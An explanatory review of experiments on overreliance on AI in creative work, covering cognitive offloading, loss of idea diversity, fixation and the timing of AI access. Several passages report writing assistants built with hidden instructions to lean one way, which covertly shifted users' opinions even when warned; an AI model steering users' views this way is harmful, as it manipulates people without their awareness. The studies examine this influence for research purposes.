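# Overreliance on AI and reduced thinking in creative work: the experiments and what they show

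## The claim that help reduces thinking, and how it is tested

Overreliance on AI means relying on an AI system's output more than its quality, or the user's own aims, justify. It is a worry in creative work because AI systems can now do a good part of the thinking involved. Someone who writes an essay or thinks up a product has to search for ideas, compare them, discard most of them and find words for the rest. Most of the research is on language models, AI systems that produce text in reply to text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues note in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) that generating ideas and creative writing were among their most common uses soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

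The argument is that people who get help from an AI model stop doing some of the thinking and come to need the help. Researchers test this mostly through experiments, in which they randomly assign volunteers to work with or without a model and then compare the two groups.

### Four claims in one

"AI makes people think less" bundles together four claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

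People may think less while they have help from AI. The usual term for this is reduced cognitive engagement, meaning that they put less attention and effort into the task. To test this, a researcher has to observe people as they work, because a good finished essay can take a lot of effort or very little.

People may also accept output they should reject. To test this, researchers need to know how good the output is, so a common method is to plant errors in some of it and count how often people accept the good and the bad output. A high acceptance rate by itself is little evidence of overreliance, because it is sensible to accept output that is nearly always right.

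The work may become less original or less varied, and the evidence for either claim is the work itself. An experimenter can judge the originality of a single idea, but variety is a property of a set, so scoring people one at a time can't show whether it has changed.

Finally, people may do worse later, once the help is gone. To check this, researchers need an unassisted test, which is a task that people do without AI after earlier work with it, and a comparison group that never had the help. Ideally, they also measure everyone's skill at the start. One team of researchers coined the phrase "cognitive debt" for this kind of delayed harm after recording the brain activity of essay writers.

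A copywriter who lets a model draft fifty slogans certainly thinks less about drafting them, but she may still choose among them carefully and write as well as ever a month later. A student may work hard alongside a model all term and then struggle without it in the exam.

### Older versions of the worry

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where a computer controls the process and a human operator monitors it. A designer who automates everything possible leaves the operator with the tasks that were too hard to automate, chiefly stepping in when something breaks. But physical skill fades without use, and operators learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result. The operator who takes over in an emergency therefore has less skill than before, even though emergencies require more. Bainbridge reported a concern that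 the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. People who learned to write before 2022 may be in much the same position as those earlier operators.

In some of Bainbridge's cases the computer only advises, which makes them even closer to the use of a language model. An operator who follows advice reacts more slowly than one who works out the sequence alone, and gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". Bainbridge argued from examples and other people's studies and ran no experiment of her own. The analogy is also limited, because a plant operator must be able to take over from the computer, while a novelist who always has access to a model may not need to write without it. Losing unaided skill matters to the novelist only if she values that skill or will one day have to work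 without the model.

Later researchers called the failure to check "automation complacency", meaning that people monitor a system too little because they trust it too much. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, reports that complacency appears when operators have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. A volunteer in a laboratory study of AI help who has only one short task may well, therefore, check a model's output more carefully than an office worker who has many other things to do.

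In 2011 the psychologists Sparrow, Liu and Wegner published four experiments on search engines and memory in the journal *Science*. People remembered less of a piece of information when they expected to have access to it later, but they remembered better where to find it. The British Psychological Society cautioned that the study had not involved the internet, and that notebooks or friends might have had the same effect on the volunteers' memories.

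A different experiment in the same paper failed to replicate, and critics often mistake that for a failure of this study. In that experiment, the paper's first, volunteers answered easy or hard trivia questions and then identified the colour in which words appeared on a screen. After hard questions they were slower with words such as "Google", supposedly because the questions had brought the internet to mind. The Center for Open Science reported in *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018) that a team of five laboratories had retested one main finding from each of 21 papers in the two journals. Thirteen held up, with effects on average about half the original size, and the colour experiment was among the eight that did not.

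Sparrow objected that the retest repeated words, used computer terms from 2006, and made people remember one number through a whole block of words, whereas the original had used a new number for each word. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence*, rebuilt the experiment to meet these objections and still found no evidence of the effect. The data from 89 volunteers were about five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did. So there is little reason to believe that hard questions automatically call the internet to mind. Neither retest tested the finding about memory.

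### Why offloading can be harmless

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a shopping list, a calculator or an outline from a language model, to reduce the mental work that a task requires. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* cites experiments in which reminders cut memory errors by a factor of ten or more. Storm and Stone, as summarised in *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments*, found that people who could save one list of words on a computer had less trouble learning the next. However, according to *Get the unbalance right*, people tend to offload more than they need to, and to offload more if they were free to do so before.

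Offloading mental work can also weaken memory, and *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) examined when this happens. In each of three experiments, 172 volunteers copied arrangements of twelve pictures from one window on a tablet to another. Only one window was visible at a time, so they could either memorise several pictures at once or offload by repeatedly looking back. In the first experiment, half of the volunteers had to wait two seconds for each look. They looked back less and did worse at the copying, but remembered the arrangements better on a surprise test afterwards. In the second, offloading still hurt memory even though volunteers knew that a test was coming. In the third, some volunteers were forced to offload as much as possible, and those who knew about the test avoided almost all of the memory loss. Offloading had freed some mental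 capacity, but whether people used it to remember the arrangements depended on whether they were trying to learn them.

People can offload much more than memory to a language model. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In dependent offloading, the user hands the core of the thinking to the AI and accepts its answer more or less as given. In autonomous offloading, the user treats the output as a starting point and compares it with their own reasoning before deciding. The researchers surveyed 589 students and young professionals, mostly Chinese, about their use of tools such as ChatGPT, Kimi and Doubao, in three rounds two weeks apart. The two habits hardly correlated (r = 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), so the same person may well do both.

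People who reported more dependent offloading tended to be less confident a month later in doing similar tasks alone (r = −0.23), while those who reported more autonomous offloading tended to be more confident (r = 0.20). Both kinds of offloading were correlated with a sense that AI was saving time and effort (r = 0.22 for each). If this is right, users can't tell from that sense which kind of offloading they are doing. But all these measures were self-reported, and the researchers did not measure confidence at the outset, so people who already doubted their abilities may have handed more work to AI.

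*Generative AI, Cognitive Offloading, and Learner Agency in Higher Education* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 123 studies and similarly distinguishes strategic offloading from offloading that displaces the learner's reasoning. It treats overreliance as a pattern of behaviour that frequency of use does not capture. Most of the evidence it reviews also cannot establish cause and effect, so the claim that help reduces thinking has to be tested mainly through experiments.

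### Scoring creative work

The simplest way to measure creative work is to have judges rate it. Researchers hide the source of each text or idea, and they generally prefer expert judges to participants' own opinions because people both overrate and underrate their own creativity. The results depend heavily on what the judges are asked. Terwiesch and colleagues asked college-age Americans whether they would buy products based on 400 ideas, 200 from business students and 200 that GPT-4 had produced in May 2023. Purchase intent was 46 to 49 per cent for GPT-4's ideas and 40 per cent for the students'. A separate panel rated the students' ideas about four points higher for novelty.

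In the Alternate Uses Test, the standard short exercise, a person gets a few minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a brick. Fluency is the number of uses listed, and originality is how uncommon they are, as judged by people or software. The two are hard to separate, because someone who lists twenty uses has more chances to include a rare one than someone who lists five. The test also doesn't represent creative work in general. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the published comparisons and found that AI systems working alone did better than people on the Alternate Uses Test but worse at creative writing.

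To measure idea diversity, researchers use software to convert each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places the text as a point in an abstract space. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The usual similarity score for a pair is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The diversity of the set is 1 minus the average score over all pairs. In a plot of ideas made by Terwiesch and colleagues, an adjustable book holder appears next to a laptop riser and far from a strap for hanging a water bottle on a backpack. Embeddings may also reflect style, so the team had a language model rephrase all 400 ideas and compared the scores before and after.

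An invented example shows how individuals can gain while the group loses. Three people each propose a use for an empty shop, first alone and then with the same language model. Judges rate the proposals out of ten. To keep the sums easy, each idea's embedding has only two numbers, so it can be drawn on a page as an arrow at some angle.

| Person | Alone | Rating | Angle | With the model | Rating | Angle |
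|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Repair workshop | 5 | 0° | Café with a repair bench | 7 | 30° |
| Tom | Seed library | 4 | 45° | Café with a seed swap | 7 | 45° |
| Yusuf | Chess club | 6 | 90° | Café with chess tables | 8 | 60° |

Everyone improves, and the average rating rises from 5 to 7.3. When people work alone, the three pairs of ideas are 45, 45 and 90 degrees apart, with cosines of 0.71, 0.71 and 0, so diversity is 0.53. With the model, the gaps shrink to 15, 15 and 30 degrees, the cosines rise to 0.97, 0.97 and 0.87, and diversity drops to 0.07. None of the three people would notice, because each sees only one proposal. The change helps a landlord who wants one decent plan, but not one who hoped to choose between different plans, because all three proposals are now for cafés. Researchers call such a fall in diversity across people homogenisation. One possible cause is fixation,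 where an early example holds people back from exploring alternatives.

Something like this turns up in real data. Holzner and colleagues found that people with AI help produced more creative work than people without it (g = 0.27), and that their ideas were less diverse (g = −0.86). The letter g stands for Hedges' g, a standardised effect size, which lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. They take the difference between the two group averages and divide it by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group:

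d = (assisted average − unassisted average) / standard deviation

Hedges' g is Cohen's d corrected downward for small samples, by about 2 per cent for two groups of twenty. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.27 means the average assisted person scores higher than roughly 61 per cent of unassisted people, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. A g of −0.86 for diversity means the average assisted score is lower than about 80 per cent of unassisted scores. Because g is the difference between the group averages divided by the spread of scores, the same half-point gain gives twice the g in a group whose scores vary half as much.

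Both figures are tentative. The creativity gain rests on 21 comparisons, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.53, and the interval reaches zero when certain single studies are left out. The loss of diversity survives the removal of any one study, but it rests on only six comparisons from four studies. For both figures, results differed between studies far more than chance would explain. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the most common models were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Terwiesch and colleagues found that newer models, working alone, generate more varied ideas than older ones, though still less varied than people's, so the diversity figure may overstate the loss that current systems cause.

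### Signs of engagement

Products can at least be compared side by side. Thinking leaves only indirect traces, and each of the common ones has a rival explanation.

Time on task is the easiest measure to record, but it can change for reasons other than how much a writer thinks. A writer may finish sooner because the model produces sentences faster than anyone can type, or take longer because checking is slow. Bainbridge described a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

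Questionnaires on effort have a different weakness. People answer them afterwards, based partly on how smoothly the work went, and work can go smoothly because they thought well or because they barely thought. Electroencephalography, which records faint voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp, does not rely on people's own reports. But composing a sentence, reading one and switching between windows involve different brain activity regardless of how hard a person is thinking, and a weaker signal could mean that the person has stopped thinking or has found an easier way to reach the same thought.

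Counts of keystrokes or of messages to a chatbot are weak measures of thinking, because people can type without paying attention. Plant managers had a similar problem when they made operators write a log of instrument readings to keep them attentive. Bainbridge observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A better test is a task that only an attentive person could do, such as catching a planted error or explaining the argument of one's own essay without looking at it.

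## Inline suggestions and opinion essays

Many email programs and word processors now suggest the rest of a sentence when the user stops typing. The user can accept the suggestion with a keystroke or ignore it. These inline suggestions are useful to researchers because the software can log every pause, suggestion and keystroke, giving them a record of the writing process as well as the finished text.

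In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether a writing assistant's inline suggestions can change people's opinions. They asked 1,506 American adults to reply to a post on a mock Reddit page with at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had an assistant running on GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), a far weaker model than those of late 2026. A hidden instruction made the model produce text in favour of social media for one group and against it for another.

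Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a later survey question, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The shift in answers was d = 0.22 with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, or about a fifth of the typical spread of answers.

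Some of the shift came from convenience. On a scale from −1 to 1, people who finished in under 160 seconds wrote posts that leaned 0.38 further towards the assistant's side than posts written without it. For people who took four to six minutes, the difference was 0.20. That is still sizeable, though, and people wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested words. Jakesch and colleagues also doubted that the model's arguments had simply persuaded people, because persuasion should have been gradual, and the posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence.

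In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what was happening instead. They had 19 people from the US and UK do the same task, again with a GPT-3-based model that favoured one side, and interviewed them right afterwards. The interviewer replayed each person's session on screen, stopped when a suggestion appeared or disappeared, and asked what the writer had been thinking. The team also re-analysed the logs of the 2023 experiment, keeping 1,291 sessions after removing incomplete and extreme ones. Because it uses the same data, the re-analysis adds detail to the earlier result but doesn't replicate it.

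### Composing without suggestions

The interviews are easiest to understand alongside the cognitive process model, an older account of writing. In the version that Bhat and colleagues use, the writer proposes an idea, translates it into language, transcribes the words onto the page, and evaluates the results along the way. One interviewee started from the memory of their wife losing friends in political arguments online. Without an assistant, a writer would turn such a memory into a claim, find a sentence for it, type the sentence and check whether it was right. These steps overlap and repeat, but the raw material comes from the writer's own memory.

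The model has changed since Hayes and Flower published the first version in 1980. Hayes (2012) recalls in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing* that they left out transcription because researchers assumed adults did it automatically. He later added it, partly because of an experiment in which writing in capital letters burdened adults as much as ordinary handwriting burdens children. He also removed planning and revision as separate processes, reasoning that writing a plan or revising a paragraph involves the same proposing, translating, transcribing and evaluating as other writing.

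An inline suggestion can take over any of the first three parts by completing a word, offering a better phrase, or bringing up a topic the writer had not considered. Bhat, Agashe and colleagues (2022), in *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, saw all of these when 14 amateur writers in India thought aloud while reviewing films with the help of GPT-2, an even older model. The writers often gave up their own wording for a suggested phrase, but the researchers never saw anyone give up an idea they had already formed. Writers who had nothing in mind were much more open to suggestions. One of them took up the topic of a film's writing from a suggestion that praised it, but disagreed and typed that the writing was "weird".

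### Reactive writing

Inline suggestions appear after a pause in typing, which is often when a writer is still working out what to say. In the 2026 interviews the delay was one or two seconds, and several people said the text arrived before they had finished a thought. One of them, a trained writer, said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." This person started typing fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing.

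After reading a suggestion, writers decide whether they agree with it, which Bhat and colleagues describe as a shift from asking "What do I think about this?" to asking "Do I agree with this suggestion?" Writers often applied a low standard. Some accepted anything that did not contradict what they had planned to write, and some took the polished prose as a sign of expertise. One had meant to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because "they weren't wrong". The clearest case of overreliance in the interviews was two people who stopped checking the suggestions. They read them in full for the first few sentences, then began pressing the tab key before reaching the end.

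The writer then elaborates on the suggestion. People shortened the accepted text, swapped in words they would normally use, and added examples from their own lives. One person accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people around the world, then described a personal experience to explain "why" it was true. In the older account, the experience would have come first and led to the claim. Even a rejected suggestion could set the direction, since two people who disagreed with the assistant's point went on to argue against it.

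Bhat and colleagues call this pattern reactive writing. It fit some participants better than others, and three of the 19 found the assistant mostly intrusive. The interviews also rely on people's accounts of their own thoughts. A replay helps them remember what was on the screen, but they may still invent a reason for a choice they made without much thought.

### Suggested topics in the essays

If writers elaborate on suggested ideas, those ideas should turn up in the words they type themselves. To check this, the team used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, two later OpenAI models, to sort the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as loneliness, news and bullying. One topic, "addiction and distraction", made up 18.6 per cent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 per cent of the text in the essays written with it. The writers typed about half of that text themselves.

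The researchers ran each comparison twice, once on the whole essay and once without the text that people had accepted directly from the model.

| How suggestions related to essays | Whole essay | Self-written text only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in topic frequency that suggestions predicted (R²) | 85% | 51% |
| Additional words on a topic per suggestion seen | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Change in the odds of writing about a topic after at least one suggestion on it | × 3.97 | × 1.65 |

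Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a topic had a 20 per cent chance of appearing in an essay, multiplying the odds by 3.97 would raise that chance to about 50 per cent, and multiplying them by 1.65 would raise it to about 29 per cent. The relationship is much weaker in self-written text, but still present.

These figures probably overstate the influence of the suggestions. The model continued whatever the writer had typed, so someone who began a sentence about addiction was likely to get a suggestion about addiction. Jakesch and colleagues found signs of this in the model's output, where 86 per cent of full-sentence suggestions took the intended side, compared with 62 per cent of those that completed a sentence the writer had begun. Some topics are also common because they occur to everybody.

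The experiment assigned the assistants at random, and people given the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people writing alone, so the assistants did change what the essays were about. But that comparison includes suggested text that people accepted. The evidence that suggestions also influenced what people typed themselves comes from the correlations and the interviews, and Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal".

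### Time, effort and control

People with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it but saved only about 7.5 per cent of their time. They spent 248 to 250 seconds on the essay on average, compared with 269 seconds for people who wrote alone. The medians, which a few very fast or slow writers can't distort, were 213 and 237 seconds. (The statistical test of the averages reports 1,512 degrees of freedom, more than 1,291 sessions could supply, so it is unclear exactly which sessions it used.)

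Reading the suggestions seems to have used up much of the time they were expected to save. Suggestions were on the screen for 109 to 112 seconds per essay, and only while the writer was not typing. People also pause when they write without suggestions, so the team simulated when suggestions would have appeared in the unassisted sessions and got 72 seconds. They attribute the difference of about 40 seconds to evaluating suggestions, and consider this a conservative estimate.

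Effort may therefore move from generating to judging without shrinking much. But time is an imperfect measure of effort. One interviewee said that reading a sentence and deciding whether to agree took less effort than coming up with one, so a minute of judging may involve less thinking than a minute of composing. The result also comes from an assistant that offered a sentence or two at a time. Someone who asks a current model for the whole essay could save far more time and judge far less. Neither study had people write without the assistant afterwards, so they can't show whether people who stop coming up with sentences themselves get worse at it.

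The writers felt in control. One noticed that the essay had drifted from a neutral starting position and was comfortable with this because the text would have been easy to take back. That view is reasonable for any single suggestion, but a writer who can only accept or reject what the model offers cannot see the topics it leaves out. In the 2023 experiment, about 34 per cent of people whose assistant shared their view thought it had affected their argument, compared with about 20 per cent of those whose assistant opposed their view. Most people in both groups called the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

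### Biased and ordinary assistants

Both teams deliberately made their assistants one-sided so that any influence would be easy to see. An assistant with no political lean would still interrupt a writer who paused to think, and it would still have to suggest one topic rather than another. Writers using ordinary inline assistants therefore probably also move from proposing ideas to judging suggestions, at least when suggestions appear as often as they did in these experiments. But a shift of opinion in one direction requires a model that leans consistently in that direction.

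Biased models can shift opinions on more than one topic. Researchers including Mor Naaman, who worked on both earlier studies, tested over 2,500 people on questions such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of them. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that warnings before or after the task made no difference. The same arguments had less effect as a fixed list than as inline suggestions, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. This fits the idea that people are influenced partly by having to deal with the suggestions as they write. Naaman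 now writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI, and a designer could build the same delay into the tool.

Studies of ordinary models, which mostly look at drafting and rewriting, disagree on the direction of the opinion shift. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70 per cent more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer. *Stance Drift* (2026) reports the opposite tendency, with neutral positions becoming opinionated as messages pass through AI systems. Mehrotra (2026), in *AI tools can quietly shift your opinions*, describes a study where AI tools consistently moved social media posts towards one side of a debate, even when told to preserve the meaning. But Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic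 Diversity*, found that the core content of texts survived polishing by a model, while differences in writing style shrank. Ordinary assistants evidently can change what a text says, but the size of the opinion shift in the 2023 experiment is a poor estimate of their effect on users.

A model can also favour one option without being biased in any obvious sense. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. Each of four analytical decisions had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent expected by chance. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, yet 77 per cent repeated the agent's talking points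 when they justified their choices. This isn't clearly overreliance, since either option was acceptable. The agent's preference on the final recommendation also had a smaller and statistically uncertain effect (17 percentage points, p = 0.069). But an ordinary agent also has to favour one option when it gives advice, so it may influence experts' analytical choices in the same way.

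## Having ideas before or after consulting a language model

Naaman's habit of writing down his own thoughts before using AI makes sense if the first ideas people see limit the ideas they have next. Psychologists studied this possibility decades before language models, using pictures and other people's suggestions. Their results give some reason to worry about early access (AI help from the start of a task) and some reason to welcome it. Late access (AI help only after a period of unaided work) has also had mixed results.

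### Fixation on examples

In 1991 Jansson and Smith published experiments in which designers worked on problems such as designing a new coffee cup. Half of them got only the brief, while the others also saw a picture of an existing solution. According to *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, designers who had seen the example included its features abnormally often in their own designs, on all four problems. Some of those features contradicted the brief, and people copied them even when instructed not to. Jansson and Smith called this design fixation.

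Design fixation, the tendency to stay close to examples one has seen, is a well-known effect, but *Fixation Effects* (1993) reports that later attempts to reproduce it were largely unsuccessful. When Purcell and Gero repeated the experiment, mechanical engineers fixated on the examples and industrial designers did not. In *Fixation or inspiration?* (2015), Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan pooled 43 design studies and found that examples led people to produce ideas from fewer categories, but that the ideas were more novel.

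*Stuck on your ideas* (Fradera, 2011) describes experiments in which Kohn and Smith found a similar narrowing in brainstorming. Students spent twenty minutes at a computer listing ways to improve their university. Those who could read three other people's ideas in a chat window came up with fewer ideas, in fewer categories, than the same number of students working alone. In a second experiment, the chat partner was secretly working for the researchers and supplied between one and twenty commonplace ideas on topics such as transport or food. Students who saw many of these ideas came up with about as many of their own as students who saw few, because they explored the suggested topics in more depth, but their ideas were less novel and fell into fewer categories.

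In a third experiment, some students saw commonplace ideas during the first half of the session only. Those who then took a five-minute break to work on an unrelated task produced 86 per cent more ideas in the second half than students who had no break. The break made no difference to students who had not seen the ideas, which suggests that it worked by loosening fixation rather than by resting people. But *An examination of fixation in brainstorming*, a dissertation with three closely matching experiments, reports mixed findings on breaks.

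### When an example arrives

In *How the group affects the mind* (2006), Nijstad and Stroebe proposed a theory that explains how the same example can either prompt ideas or block them. The theory, called search for ideas in associative memory (SIAM), treats having ideas as a repeated search with two stages. A person first retrieves a cluster of related knowledge from long-term memory, such as what they know about hotels, and then uses its features (rooms, a pool, low prices) to produce ideas. What they retrieve depends on what is already on their mind, including the wording of the problem and their own last idea, so a cluster already in use is likely to come up again.

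Suppose one of Kohn and Smith's students reads a suggestion about campus buses. It reminds her of what she knows about transport, and she thinks of bus routes, then parking, then cycle lanes. If she had run out of ideas, she has gained three, but if she was halfway through a good line of thought about the canteen, the suggestion may have ended it, and she may stay on transport for some time.

The theory therefore predicts that examples help most when people are stuck. *Providing Timely Examples Improves the Quantity and Quality of Generated Ideas* (Siangliulue, Chan and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 97 online workers, who had fifteen minutes to invent products using a fabric that can display images. The examples were other people's ideas. One group could request them, another got them after 30 seconds without typing, a third got them every three minutes whether or not they were stuck,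 and a fourth saw none.

People who got examples when they were idle had the most ideas (13.8 on average), and people who got them on a fixed schedule had the fewest (8.8). Those who requested examples and those who saw none both averaged about 10.9. Only the gap between the idle and scheduled groups was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that badly timed examples are worse than none. Independent raters found the ideas of people who requested examples more novel than those of people who saw none. However, the researchers had dropped seven of the 26 people in the group that could request examples because they did so once or never, and those who remained may have been keener than average.

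In *Semantically Far Inspirations Considered Harmful?*, Chan, Siangliulue and colleagues (2017) asked 245 people to invent themed weddings and report when they got stuck. Among people who received suggestions while their ideas were still flowing, those given suggestions unrelated to their last idea were more likely to get stuck than those given related ones. People who received unrelated suggestions throughout the task worked more slowly than people who received none, and their ideas were no more novel. But an earlier experiment by Kulkarni and colleagues, which Siangliulue's team set out to refine, found that early or repeated examples improved creative work and late ones did not.

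In SIAM, then, the deciding factor is whether a person is stuck, which elapsed time or a count of ideas can only approximate. A tool that unlocks a language model after three ideas will interrupt some people who were about to have a fourth.

### Three ideas first

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of delay. They asked 60 people recruited online for as many arguments as possible in support of a claim. Some had to argue that excessive daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain health conditions, and others that urine makes a jellyfish sting worse. The researchers told everyone to reason logically and not to worry about the facts. GPT-4 was available in an on-screen panel, with ready-made prompts that each requested four short ideas. Half the participants could use the panel from the start, and the others only after saving three ideas of their own.

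| Average result | Model from the start | Model after three ideas | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas submitted | 3.87 | 5.57 | 0.063 |
| Similarity to the model's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.006 |
| Autonomy (1–7) | 3.42 | 4.40 | 0.007 |
| Ownership (1–7) | 3.97 | 4.99 | 0.001 |
| Creative self-efficacy (1–7) | 4.63 | 5.30 | 0.018 |
| Credit to oneself (1–7) | 3.37 | 4.27 | 0.029 |
| Credit to the model (1–7) | 5.37 | 4.23 | 0.007 |

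The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if timing had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Autonomy here means feeling in control of the writing, ownership means feeling that the result is one's own, and creative self-efficacy means believing that one can produce creative work.

According to the paper's abstract, early access reduced the number of original ideas, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference in the number of ideas falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the count includes ideas that people took from the model as well as their own.

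The similarity result is statistically stronger but harder to interpret. People in the late group wrote at least three of their ideas before seeing any suggestions, so they couldn't have copied those ideas from the model. Those ideas would lower the group's average similarity even if the model influenced their later ideas as strongly as it influenced the early group's.

Another problem is that the score rises with the number of suggestions a person received. Qin and colleagues compared each idea with every suggestion the person had received, squared the similarities, added them up and took the square root. An idea with a similarity of 0.3 to each of four suggestions scores 0.6. With nine such suggestions it scores 0.9, even though the person copied no more closely. People who had the model throughout had more opportunity to request suggestions, which may account for part of the gap. The team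 found a similar pattern using embeddings instead of shared words, but they kept the rest of the calculation the same, so that result has the same problem.

If early access caused fixation, each person's ideas should also have been less varied. The researchers found no significant difference in variety (p = 0.189), and the sign of their test statistic suggests that the early group's ideas were slightly more varied, if anything.

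### Timing or required effort

The late group also had more to do, because its members had to think of three arguments before they could use GPT-4. People in the early group could submit three of GPT-4's arguments and finish, and one of them wrote, "The AI did all the writing." The late group spent an average of 711 seconds on the task, compared with 575 for the early group.

The extra time probably doesn't explain the whole difference in the number of ideas, since the late group worked 24 per cent longer and submitted 44 per cent more. But it is hard to say how much of the rest is due to timing. People who have written three arguments themselves have good reason to feel that the result is theirs, and they might feel the same if they had written them after using the model. An experiment could isolate timing by requiring both groups to write three ideas alone, one group before using the model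 and the other after. Qin and colleagues also had no group that worked without AI, so they can't show whether early access did harm or late access helped.

A rule that users must write three ideas before consulting the model would change both the timing of their ideas and the effort they put in. Someone designing a writing tool has less need to separate the two than someone who wants to know why the rule works. If the benefit comes from effort, a tool could open the model immediately and ask for the user's own ideas later.

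The effect on creative self-efficacy is also smaller than the difference in final scores, because the late group already scored higher before the task (5.36 against 5.09). The late group's score then barely changed, while the early group's fell by 0.47 points. Only the early group's change was statistically significant, but Qin and colleagues did not report testing directly whether the two changes differed.

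### Autonomy and ownership as an explanation

Qin and colleagues proposed that late access works through people's feelings about the task. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through intermediate steps. In their model, having ideas first increases autonomy, autonomy increases ownership, ownership increases creative self-efficacy, and people with more creative self-efficacy produce more ideas. Each link was statistically significant.

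Multiplying the links shows how much the chain explains. Late access raised autonomy by 0.983 points. Each point of autonomy went with 0.632 points of ownership, each point of ownership with 0.366 points of self-efficacy, and each point of self-efficacy with 1.603 more ideas:

0.983 × 0.632 × 0.366 × 1.603 ≈ 0.36 ideas

The groups differed by 1.7 ideas, so the chain accounts for about a fifth of the difference. The estimated direct effect of timing, which does not operate through these feelings, was much larger at 1.56 ideas, though also uncertain (p = 0.084). Similarity to the model's ideas did not depend on the feelings in this analysis.

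Even that fifth is doubtful, because participants reported their feelings after they had finished. One of the five statements measuring creative self-efficacy was "I had a lot of good ideas during the task". Someone who has just submitted eight ideas is likely to agree, so the number of ideas may have raised self-efficacy, not the other way round. The link between autonomy and ownership may also be due in large part to wording, because some of the questions were nearly the same. The autonomy questions asked whether the person was writing and the AI assisting, or the reverse, and one of the ownership questions asked whether the person was the main contributor.

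The finding that people feel more ownership when they have their own ideas first is more convincing than the proposal that ownership improves their output. Some people value ownership for its own sake, and for them it would be reason enough to wait before consulting a language model.

### Higher ratings with early suggestions

In *Creative Momentum Transfer* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), expert judges rated people's ideas higher when they saw AI suggestions early. The experiment asked 247 people to propose ways to reduce plastic pollution in cities, over two rounds of five to seven minutes. One group saw two or three suggestions written by GPT-4 at the start of the first round, another saw the same suggestions at the start of the second, and a control group saw none. Participants could not chat with the model.

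Three experts rated the final proposals on seven-point scales. Both early groups scored higher than the late groups, which scored higher than the control group. The highest average was 6.01, for people who saw the suggestions early under the heading "AI-generated ideas", compared with 4.94 for the control group. That early group's proposals were also the most similar to the suggestions, with an average semantic distance (lower means more similar) of 0.59, compared with 0.84 for the control group. Fan and colleagues call this anchoring, which is much the same as fixation.

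GPT-4's suggestions probably account for part of the higher score. They had scored 5.3 out of 7 for creativity in a pilot, and a participant who adopted a good suggestion would get credit for it. The experts saw clear differences in novelty and usefulness but not in originality (p = 0.358), which is odd because novelty and originality mean nearly the same thing.

The late groups improved most between rounds, by up to 0.88 points, while the control group gained 0.14. Fan and colleagues describe this as a "pivot" that encourages more divergent thinking. But the late groups' distance from the suggestions also fell by 0.23, so they mostly moved towards GPT-4's ideas, though they still ended up further from those ideas than the early groups did. One participant described seeing "an entirely different angle" after settling on a plan, which is the effect SIAM predicts for a well-timed example.

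Effort and timing are mixed here too, but in a different way, because the early groups had two rounds to develop the suggestions and the late groups had one. With a third round, the late groups might have caught up.

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, early suggestions seem to have most helped people who already had plenty of ideas. Before the task, everyone took a two-minute Alternate Uses Test about a brick. In the groups that got early suggestions, each additional use a person listed was associated with a final score 0.12 to 0.16 points higher, while in the control group the number of uses made no difference. These results give little support to the paper's recommendation of early suggestions for less creative users.

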